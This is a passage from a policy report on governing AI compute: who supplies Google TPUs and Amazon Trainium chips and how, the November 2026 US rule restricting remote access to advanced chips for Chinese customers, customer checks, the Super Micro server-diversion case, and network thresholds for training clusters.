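Google has by far the largest programme, with almost 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs at the end of 2025. TPUs run Gemini and the AI features in Google's other products. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors in October that TPUs also serve more than 100 "significant TPU customers", according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) names three of them: the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Anthropic, a much larger customer, has signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, most of it in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

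Amazon's Trainium has fewer large users. Amazon runs much of Bedrock, its service for using different companies' AI models, on Trainium. Its customers include Pinterest, Uber and Nasdaq, but the chip business still depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). So far all of these customers have rented the chips from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

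The size of Amazon's programme is hard to judge from its accounts. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amazon's chip business, which includes a general-purpose processor called Graviton, was bringing in more than $25 billion a year by the summer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also given a figure of $50 billion a year, but that is what the business would bring in if Amazon sold its chips directly and counted those that AWS uses itself. The difference between the two figures therefore does not represent growth.

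Microsoft designed Maia for its Azure cloud, and Meta first designed MTIA to help choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI leaves both out of its estimates of compute ownership because the two companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. Both companies still rely mainly on Nvidia for AI work, so a rule that missed Maia and MTIA would leave out little computing power today. MTIA would still be awkward to regulate, because Meta uses the chips itself and a duty to check customers would have no effect.

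These companies all still buy from Nvidia. Amazon and Nvidia announced in August that AWS would install two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*. A large cloud company therefore runs at least two kinds of hardware in its data centres, and it may own both but control the firmware of only one.

### Three ways to supply a TPU

Google rents out TPUs in its own cloud, sells TPU systems for customers' data centres and supplies TPUs to a joint venture with the American investment company Blackstone. Kurian described all three arrangements to investors in September, according to ServerNews.

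Renting out TPUs is the oldest method and the easiest to supervise, because Google keeps the chips and holds the customer's account details, payment records and hours of use. It may know much less about what the chips are used for, especially if the customer uses confidential computing. The ordinary export licence covers only Google's own shipments of TPUs to certain countries, not rentals. Since November 2026, however, Google may also need permission if one of its data centres abroad supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

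Alphabet began selling TPUs directly this year. On 29 April it told investors that it would start delivering them to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". Its $462 billion backlog of cloud orders included these hardware sales but consisted mostly of ordinary cloud contracts. Hardwareluxx, citing Alphabet's latest quarterly report, writes that the company has signed a limited number of contracts for TPU hardware. Alphabet recorded the first revenue from them in the second quarter and expects most of the rest in 2027.

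A buyer gets a complete system, which Kurian said includes the hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking (Haranas). This probably makes TPUs less attractive to smugglers than Nvidia's GPUs, which a trader can resell in ordinary servers to buyers who already have the software. But once Google has delivered the system, the customer holds the records and decides who uses it. Google knows the buyer and the delivery address, and it may learn more through maintenance, depending on the contract.

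Whether a sale needs an export licence depends on where the chips are going. Google can sell TPUs to an American company for a data centre in Texas without one, but if the company wants them in a country covered by the export rules, the TPUs need a licence just as Nvidia's GPUs would. Google may not always be the one that has to apply. In April Epoch AI wrote that Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, so a regulator who collected sales records only from Google could miss some of the largest deliveries.

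The joint venture is a new cloud company, since named Crux AI. Blackstone announced it on 18 May 2026, committing $5 billion in equity and planning to have 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. Google supplies the TPUs, software and services, and the chief executive, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, spent more than two decades at Google. But Blackstone is the majority owner, according to The Daily Upside's *Blackstone Invests $5 Billion in New Neocloud Partnership with Google*. Campbell's *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* describes Blackstone's commitment as a promise to buy 500 megawatts' worth of TPUs for the company to use.

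Crux therefore holds its customers' accounts and can close them, as Google can with its own customers. Google could still withhold software updates or new chips if Crux served a customer it shouldn't, but Google would first have to find out. Crux is based in the United States, within easy reach of American regulators. Blackstone's announcement did not give the locations of Crux's data centres, and any outside the country would face the same rules as Google's overseas data centres.

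| | Rented in Google's cloud | Sold to a customer | Supplied to Crux AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chip? | Google | The customer | Crux AI |
| Who can see its use? | Google | The customer | Crux AI |
| Who can cut off a user? | Google | The customer | Crux AI |
| What can Google still withhold? | Everything | Updates, service and further chips | Updates, service and further chips |
| When does an export licence apply? | When Google ships chips to certain countries | When the seller or buyer ships chips to certain countries | When Google or Crux ships chips to certain countries |
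| Can the remote-access rule apply? | Yes, to data centres abroad | Yes, if the customer rents out chips abroad | Yes, to data centres abroad |

### How Meta gets its TPUs

Meta may soon use all three routes at once. In April, Bloomberg reported that Meta had signed a multi-year deal worth billions of dollars to use TPUs through Google Cloud. On 22 October, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production. The headline places the chips in Meta's own data centers, which would fit The Daily Upside's May account of TPU sales to Meta. But the announcement behind the October story was about software, so it is weak evidence of how many TPUs Meta has in its own data centers.

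Meta is close to leasing about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux, which would be 75% of the capacity Crux plans to offer next year, according to Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Meta is also negotiating a separate contract with Google Cloud, and each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Neither had been signed by early December, and the terms could change. 聯合新聞網's *Google晶片版圖再下一城！Meta傳接近敲定數百億美元租約 包下TPU大單* reports that the Crux lease would last five years.

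If these deals go through, a government that wants to know how much TPU capacity Meta uses will need records from Google, Crux and Meta. Meta could also become a supplier. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that a business renting out Meta's spare AI capacity "makes sense", according to Infobae. A start-up could then rent a TPU from Meta, which leases it from Crux, which got it from Google. Google, which designed the chip and wrote its software, would not know who the start-up was. Nvidia's chips are hard to track because they pass through a similar chain of resellers, but here the chip would stay in one building.

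Crux has asked banks to raise a planned loan from $22 billion to $29 billion to buy more chips. The Information reported that Blackstone also wants several times as many TPUs as it planned in May, according to 李's *AI算力投资再加码，黑石据称准备大幅提高谷歌TPU采购量*. If lenders took the chips as security and Crux failed, the TPUs could end up with an owner Google did not choose. Regulators should decide in advance who must report such a transfer.

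### Oracle, Amazon and the AI developers

Oracle has no accelerator of its own and has built its large AI clusters with chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. But in October, Kurian named Oracle and Crux as providers through which customers would be able to get TPU systems. If Oracle runs the systems in its own data centres, it will hold the customer records. A regulator would then have only two large American cloud companies to supervise, up from one.

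Amazon moved towards outside sales during the year. In June its chip chief, Peter DeSantis, said at a conference in Paris that the company was in talks to sell Trainium for use in other companies' data centres. He declined to name possible buyers but noted growing demand outside the United States for locally run computing, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). Jassy spoke of a "real chance" of outside sales when Amazon reported its second-quarter results, and in October he said that Amazon intended to begin them in late 2027. Amazon has not published prices or a way to order.

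Amazon has started testing its Trainium chips in data centres run by other companies, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026). Like Google, it plans to sell integrated systems instead of individual chips. Its engineers have to make these systems work with other companies' network equipment, a problem Amazon can avoid in its own data centres.

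Lower prices will attract some buyers to Amazon's chips. iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium3 costs $20,000 to $25,000, while a comparable Nvidia GB200 costs $53,000. Amazon's advantage fell to about 14% once SemiAnalysis included running costs and performance in practice, which is a modest reward for the work of switching. In 2025, Anthropic needed dozens of developers and Amazon's help to get more than a million Trainium chips working, and one software company gave up despite similar help.

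Amazon also has a reason to keep most of its chips. TSMC can deliver only a limited number each year, so every Trainium that Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out. Jassy said selling a chip brings in revenue at once, but renting it out earns more in total because the chip works for five or six years. Amazon expects to review the balance between selling and renting about once a year. The shortage at TSMC may therefore limit outside sales of Trainium more than any regulation does, and those sales could grow quickly if the shortage eased.

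AI developers are also moving into chip design. OpenAI has developed a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom to run models it has already trained, according to Hardwareluxx. Anthropic is building a chip design team, iDNES.cz reports, and is also buying TPUs. If a developer owns its chips and the data centre they run in, no outside cloud operator can see its training runs or refuse to host them.

In August Morgan Stanley forecast that Google's sales of TPU systems would rise from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of this year to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc. The bank expected revenue of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or roughly $26 billion per gigawatt. Crux's first 500 megawatts would be about a sixth of the 2027 total, so if the forecast is right, most of these systems will go to other buyers. But this is one bank's estimate of a business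 that had barely begun, and Alphabet's own statements support the forecast's timing but not its size.

### Concentrated control or ordinary exports

One view is that cloud-designed chips make regulation easier because they give a few American companies a great deal of compute. The government knows where these companies are and can regulate them directly, without having to catch chips at a border or add a tracking device to each one. But much of the compute owned by the five largest hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI compute, is Nvidia chips, so control depends more on who owns and operates the chips than on who designed them. Microsoft can cut off a customer who rents its Nvidia GPUs just as Google can cut off one who rents a TPU.

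Until recently, only the cloud providers that designed these chips could own them. This advantage for government control disappears when Google sells a TPU. The opposing view is that outside sales turn these chips into ordinary exports, and that governments will know less about them than about Nvidia's products. Some evidence supports this. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue separately and regularly tells investors what share comes from the largest cloud companies (slightly over 50% in the quarter that ended in January 2026), while Alphabet includes TPU sales in its cloud revenue. Epoch AI has so far assigned every TPU to Google and plans to revisit that method now that other companies are buying them. Nvidia has also begun to require some foreign cloud companies to use tracking software, and Google would need something similar for the TPUs it sells.

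But these are mostly gaps in what the public knows. When a TPU or an Nvidia GPU needs an export licence, BIS receives an application naming the buyer and destination. If it has or obtains the legal power, BIS could also order Google and Broadcom to report their other sales. The reports would be short because the number of contracts is limited. Collecting the same information about Nvidia's thousands of indirect customers would be much harder.

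The known buyers of TPU systems also give little cause for concern about smuggling. Anthropic, Meta and Crux are large American companies with a lot to lose, and Anthropic's new capacity will be mostly in the United States. These sales still leave control with a few American firms, although there are more of them than a year ago. TPUs will be more like ordinary exports if Google and Amazon start selling to the foreign customers DeSantis described. A telecoms company or government may want locally run computing because an American cloud provider could switch off its service, and it would probably object to location checks or remote licences for the same reason.

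The larger change so far is inside the United States, where export law doesn't apply. When an AI developer moves from rented TPUs to its own, Google can no longer see its customer records or training runs, and no licence application replaces that information. A reporting duty could fill part of this gap by requiring the seller to report the buyer, the site and the number of chips, and the new owner to report any later transfer. These terms would be easiest to write into the first contracts, before Amazon begins its own sales and owners start transferring the chips.

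## Customer checks and licences for rented computing power

A data centre's operator can see which customer is using a rented chip and close the account, whoever designed the chip. Governments can therefore make operators identify their customers and the customers' owners through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They can also require a licence before certain customers get more than a set amount of compute. The United States has applied both requirements to data centres abroad since 19 November 2026.

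### What an operator knows and what it can infer

An operator can use its billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Even at peak speed, 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days could perform only about half of the 10²⁶ operations at which President Biden's executive order required a report. The operator could therefore rule out a training run above the threshold without looking at the customer's data, if the customer rented no computing power elsewhere.

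The operator also measures electricity use and network traffic to keep the building running. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. The chips exchange results at regular intervals, so their power use and internal traffic follow a regular pattern. Chips that answer users' questions tend to be busier when the users are awake and to exchange more data with computers outside the building.

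Researchers have trained software to recognise the type of job from such patterns, with a reported accuracy of about 95%, but the users in that work had no reason to disguise what they were doing. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could add pauses, mix in other jobs or spread the run over several accounts. Each method would slow the run or raise its cost, though perhaps not by enough to deter a well-funded company.

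Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of an operator's 10,000 jobs are training runs that matter to a regulator, and the software correctly classifies 95% of those runs and 95% of the other jobs. It would flag 95 of the 100 runs, along with 495 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct. Such flags are reliable enough for deciding which customers to question, but not for cutting customers off automatically.

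Operators also differ in how much they can see of a customer's activity. A company that runs a model on a customer's behalf may be able to read the requests. One that rents out whole servers may see little beyond power use and network traffic, and a landlord that supplies only space and electricity may not know how many chips are in the room. Confidential computing can hide a customer's data from the operator, but not the number of chips used or the hours they are used for.

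An operator needs documents to establish who owns the customer, because none of these measurements show it. Until recently, operators had few reasons under American law to ask for such documents.

### Customer checks before November 2026

Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for American cloud providers, and the department did so in January 2024. The proposal would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on emergency economic powers rather than export law, so it could cover chips that never left the United States.

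President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but an order he had signed at the end of his first term to combat hacking still provided a basis for checking customers' identities. The proposal doesn't appear to have become a binding rule, though, and American cloud providers still have no general duty of the kind it described.

Officials then used chip export rules to address remote access. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2026 BIS allowed some chip sales to China under conditions published in the Federal Register. One condition required the Chinese recipient to run rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

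Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent access abroad to chips they couldn't buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The National Law Review links these imports to data centres built to serve China. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally.

### The limit of 12 million

BIS announced its remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. The announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The rule applies while BIS accepts comments for 60 days. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives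 the deadline as 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster gives 19 January. The 60th day is the 18th, a federal holiday, which probably explains the difference.

Its main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide certain customers with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips concerned. The customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The most important of these countries is China, which here includes Hong Kong.

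An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. For Nvidia's newer B300, the National Law Review calculates that 223 are enough to exceed it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice the new limit each year without a licence. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so the new limit corresponds to roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the size that the 2025 guidance singled out.

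The limit restricts the biggest projects but lets Chinese companies keep renting smaller amounts of computing power for research. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A company that rented 757 H100s could use that many chip-hours in about five months. The leading American developers have clusters with hundreds of times as many chips.

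TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long it uses them. Renting 1,000 H100s for a day would exceed it, but renting 700 for a year would not, even though that is about 255 times as many chip-hours.

Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". These are sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must also add together separate customers. If so, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit together, even though each is well under it alone.

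A customer can probably also divide its work between unconnected operators, each supplying 700 chips. This would hamper a large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances. It would matter much less for running many copies of a finished model.

### 500 chips, then 300 more

An operator in Japan with 3,000 H100s might rent 500 of them to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The subsidiary counts because its ultimate parent is in China. The 500 rented chips have an aggregate TPP of 500 times 15,832, or about 7.9 million, so section 744.24 doesn't require a licence.

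The customer then asks for 300 more, which would bring the total to about 12.7 million. The operator now needs a licence even if the extra chips are already in its building, because BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within Japan. Whoever possesses the chips must get the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

| What the operator provides | Aggregate TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
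|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| 757 H100s at one site | 11.98 million | No |
| 800 H100s at one site | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 at one site and 300 at a linked site | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 directly and 300 through a reseller | 12.7 million | Yes, if the operator knows who the reseller's customer is |
| 800, all for recommending videos, with a report to BIS | 12.7 million | No |

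Crossing the limit may lead to more than one licence application. The wording covers chips destined for a data centre that provides the restricted access, whichever customer will use them. If the operator later orders 1,000 GPUs for a Japanese bank, its supplier may need a licence for those too, which gives operators a strong reason to stop at 757.

BIS will decide applications case by case. It applies a stricter policy, a presumption of refusal, to sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese companies, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The difference makes some sense, because an operator can still end a rental. BIS could also attach conditions to the licence, such as a cap on the number of chips or a requirement to keep usage records.

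### The exclusion for recommender systems

The last row of the table depends on an exclusion for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and posts. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The system must be designed and used only for this purpose, so one that also generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. The exporter or operator must also report the arrangement to BIS.

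This exclusion could be large, because Chinese retail and video companies need a lot of compute for recommendations. It is also hard to police, because the same H100s can rank videos by day and train a language model at night, and the billing records would look identical. An operator would have to rely on the customer's word or on the kind of workload classification that has worked with cooperative users.

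### What suppliers and operators have to find out

The licence requirement depends on what a company knows, and in export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly likely. Without further rules, a chip supplier could protect itself by asking no questions. BIS therefore expects suppliers to get information about a data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping the chips.

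A server company must therefore check its customer's customers, and sometimes go a step further. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains, helps to train or provides a model for a Chinese company. Suppose an Australian start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and sells access to its model to a retailer in Shanghai. The Japanese operator may need to know about that contract, but its agreement with the start-up probably gives it no right to see it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to renegotiate such agreements.

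Suppliers that ship covered chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs permission from BIS. This makes it harder for the recipient to claim it didn't know the rule. BIS can also notify a particular company that specified shipments need a licence, which lets officials act on intelligence about one data centre without rewriting the regulations.

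Like Nvidia's tracking requirement, these duties put pressure on operators that need new chips. They are less effective if an operator already has enough chips, or if a supplier accepts questionnaire answers without checking them.

### Existing customers and the February deadline

The rule has no general exemption for existing contracts. A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to the listed companies must get a licence within 90 days if it wants to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027. Applying by then isn't enough, so the outcome depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications.

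BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to expect the term to cover anything over 12 million TPP. The more basic difficulty, according to WilmerHale, is that BIS did not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Section 744.24 restricts exports and transfers, but an operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 has neither exported anything nor changed how it uses its chips. BIS's only leverage over such an operator may be the threat of cutting off its future supplies.

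For chips that were already in transit on 19 November, the earlier rules apply if the delivery is complete within 30 days.

### Five countries and a monthly report

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers diversion more likely there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Officials deciding on applications will consider how good a country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

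Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as the exporter reports to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review, each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If Google sends TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore, for example, BIS should receive a count of them, giving officials figures for at least some of the chips that outsiders can only estimate.

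The monthly reports cover deliveries, not rentals, so they won't show who uses the chips. The exemption for American companies applies only to the five-country licence. Microsoft could bring GPUs into Malaysia without that licence but would still need permission under section 744.24 to rent 800 H100s there to a Chinese company.

### Chips inside the United States

A Chinese company can avoid section 744.24 by renting computing power in Virginia instead of Malaysia. The section restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in an American data centre hasn't been through any of these. The National Law Review concludes that the rule by its terms doesn't cover such rentals, however large they are.

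BIS justified the rule by citing the danger that Chinese companies could train advanced models on American chips, and a model trained on those chips in Virginia would be just as capable. American sites are less worrying in other ways, because their operators are within reach of American courts and investigators, and other rules forbid Americans to knowingly support foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have learned about some of these rentals. Without it, officials depend on what cloud companies choose to report or on specific legal demands for records.

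The gap may also give Chinese customers a reason to move their work to American data centres, where the customers would be easier to monitor if someone were required to do it.

### Hidden owners and the Megaspeed case

BIS wants KYC checks to cover indirect ownership and control, not just the location of a customer's head office, so that companies can't escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. According to Holland & Knight, BIS seems to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership.

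A determined customer can still make it hard to find out who controls it, by using a friendly shareholder, a loan that gives the lender a veto or a private agreement that appears in no company register. Cloud operators have little experience with such arrangements, and they earn money by accepting the customer. Banks have large compliance departments and have checked who owns their customers for decades, but they still miss some owners.

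In October 2025 The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and large buyer of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. It also reported that Megaspeed had grown out of a Chinese games company. Nvidia said it had looked into the matter and found no reason to believe that anyone was diverting the chips. The allegations remain unproven.

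An investigator would have to find out where the chips of a company in this position were, who had used them and who controlled the company. If chips had gone to China without a licence, that would be ordinary smuggling, the only one of these cases that location checks would help detect. If the chips had stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers had rented them, an inspector would find none missing, and many lawyers at the time would have considered the rentals legal. If people in China secretly controlled the company, the original purchases could have needed a licence even if every chip was in its place.

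### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was none of these. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, it wrote that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

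The new rule avoids a direct contradiction by regulating the chip instead of the service. BIS has long restricted what foreign owners may do with American goods after delivery. On this view, serving a Chinese customer is a use of the chip, and changing to that use is a transfer. The argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve China, because BIS then has an actual export to license. It is weaker when an operator leaves its existing chips in place and accepts a new customer.

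BIS also weakened its case by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. Opponents can argue that BIS would not have wanted a new law if the old one were enough. Supporters can reply that agencies often seek clearer wording for powers they believe they already have, to avoid lawsuits.

BIS's claim about what an earlier rule covers is more doubtful. The rule, from October 2023, requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or another listed country. BIS now says that this has always included chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of the data centre's total compute. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

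This older test has no minimum size. If a data centre has 900 H100s and rents 500 to a Chinese company, the rented chips are well below the new limit of 12 million TPP. But the customer has 56% of the compute, so on BIS's reading the supplier needed a licence to send the chips there for that customer. A company that did this in 2024 could cite BIS's published guidance in its defence. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and punishing companies for those deployments would raise the question of whether they had fair warning.

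A court may not settle the matter soon. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control act from the usual lawsuits against agency rules, so the first real test could come when BIS tries to fine an operator. Many companies will comply before then, because a halt in chip supplies would cost them more than they could gain by winning a case years later.

### What two bills would add

The Remote Access Security Act would put remote access through cloud services explicitly within the government's export-control powers. This would remove most of the doubt about future rules, including those for operators that merely change customers. Depending on its final wording, it could also let BIS regulate foreign customers' use of chips inside the United States. It would not make BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule correct after the fact or help an operator uncover a hidden owner. The bill has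 some support in both parties but has not become law.

The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, covers chip sales. As introduced, it would let Congress review licences to export advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews large arms sales, and block a licence by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he supported. The review would still force the administration to defend individual licences in public.

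If Congress does not pass these bills, either separately or as part of other legislation, before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If Congress used the AI Overwatch Act to block sales to China, more Chinese developers would look for chips to rent, and BIS would have a greater need for secure legal authority over rentals.

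## Servers, networks and data-centre sites

Customer checks show who rents a chip, but not whether every chip an exporter shipped reached the data centre. Server assemblers and data-centre operators can help verify that. Many of them handle chips from more than one vendor, so a rule for them doesn't have to mention Nvidia.

### Why the controls follow a chip into a server

A typical AI server holds eight accelerators on one board, with direct links between them. One or two ordinary processors distribute work to the accelerators, and network cards connect the server to others. Nvidia sells the boards with the GPUs already attached, and a server maker adds the rest, including the memory, power supplies and cooling. In some newer Nvidia systems, 72 GPUs fill a rack and work much like one large machine.

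In October 2022, BIS created category 4A090, which extends the chip controls to boards, servers and racks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

A server can also fit other categories on the control list, such as encryption equipment. The 2022 rule covered such servers with a general phrase for any other listed item that met the performance limits. A year later BIS replaced the phrase with specific paragraphs, labelled ".z", in nine other categories (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). An exporter who looked up a server as encryption equipment would then find the chip restriction in the same entry.

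Whether a server is controlled depends on its individual chips, not their combined speed. Eight of Nvidia's H20s, the weaker chip it designed for China, have a total TPP of about 19,000, compared with roughly 15,800 for one H100. But 4A090 didn't cover a server full of H20s, because no single chip exceeded the threshold. A rule meant to limit how much computing power someone can assemble has to count the chips' combined performance.

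### What server makers know about buyers

A server maker knows which machines it built, who ordered them and where it sent them, and it can ask who will use them. Super Micro, a Californian competitor of Taiwan's Foxconn, accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. Its records would therefore give investigators a good view of one part of the market. The reliability of such records is at issue in a criminal case.

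In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that false records presented this company as the final user, and that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

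Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against both remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

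If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 to $500,000, then $2.5 billion would buy servers containing 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs in total. Prosecutors have not said that every server went to China.

According to prosecutors, Super Micro's staff had to approve the allocations, its files listed an end user, and its compliance team audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. But insiders allegedly helped mislead the people doing these checks, and prosecutors also allege an attempt to deceive a Commerce Department inspection. More paperwork wouldn't solve this problem, because the same insiders could supply it. Signed replies from working chips would be harder to fake than a delivery record.

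The timing of the shipments also matters for how much notice governments give of new controls. Around a fifth of the shipments by value left shortly before the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for Southeast Asia was due to start in May 2025. BIS had published that rule in January, giving buyers four months' warning. The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS released its text, which left much less time for a rush of orders.

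### Trackers in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected AI chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five others in the server business said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro, including servers with Nvidia and AMD chips.

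These sources said BIS is typically involved, but Reuters could not find out how often investigators use the trackers. Dell said it was not aware of such a government programme. Nvidia said it doesn't put secret trackers in its products. This doesn't contradict the report, because the sources didn't say who installed the trackers.

A tracker works with any vendor's chip and needs no firmware or help from the chip's designer. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and the tracker can't show what happens to the chips once someone separates the two. Trackers are therefore useful for building a case against a particular trader, while electronic location checks would be better for routinely monitoring thousands of machines.

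### Why training needs fast links

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters. In a common arrangement, each chip works on a different batch of text and calculates a small correction to every parameter. The chips must then combine their corrections before the next step, so that they all continue from the same version of the model. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle while they wait for this exchange to finish.

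If a model has 10 billion parameters and each correction takes up two bytes, every chip that sends its full set of corrections once per step sends 20 gigabytes each time. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so this takes 1.6 seconds per step, or about 44 hours over 100,000 steps. An internet connection of one gigabit a second would need 160 seconds per step, or about six months for the whole run, not counting calculation time.

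Engineers can shorten these delays by compressing the corrections, sending them while the chips are still calculating, or combining them less often. For very large models, though, they also have to divide single calculations between chips, which requires much faster links than those in this example. A large training run therefore normally takes place in one cluster, a group of servers with a dedicated high-speed network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists methods for training across distant sites among the main threats to controls on compute.

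A single server or rack is often enough to run a finished model and answer a user's question, so a government that watched only for fast networks would overlook a lot of AI use.

### A threshold for the whole cluster

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had an internal network running at more than 100 gigabits a second.

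The definition didn't mention a vendor or a product. The number of chips needed to meet it depends only on each chip's speed, shown here for 8-bit operations.

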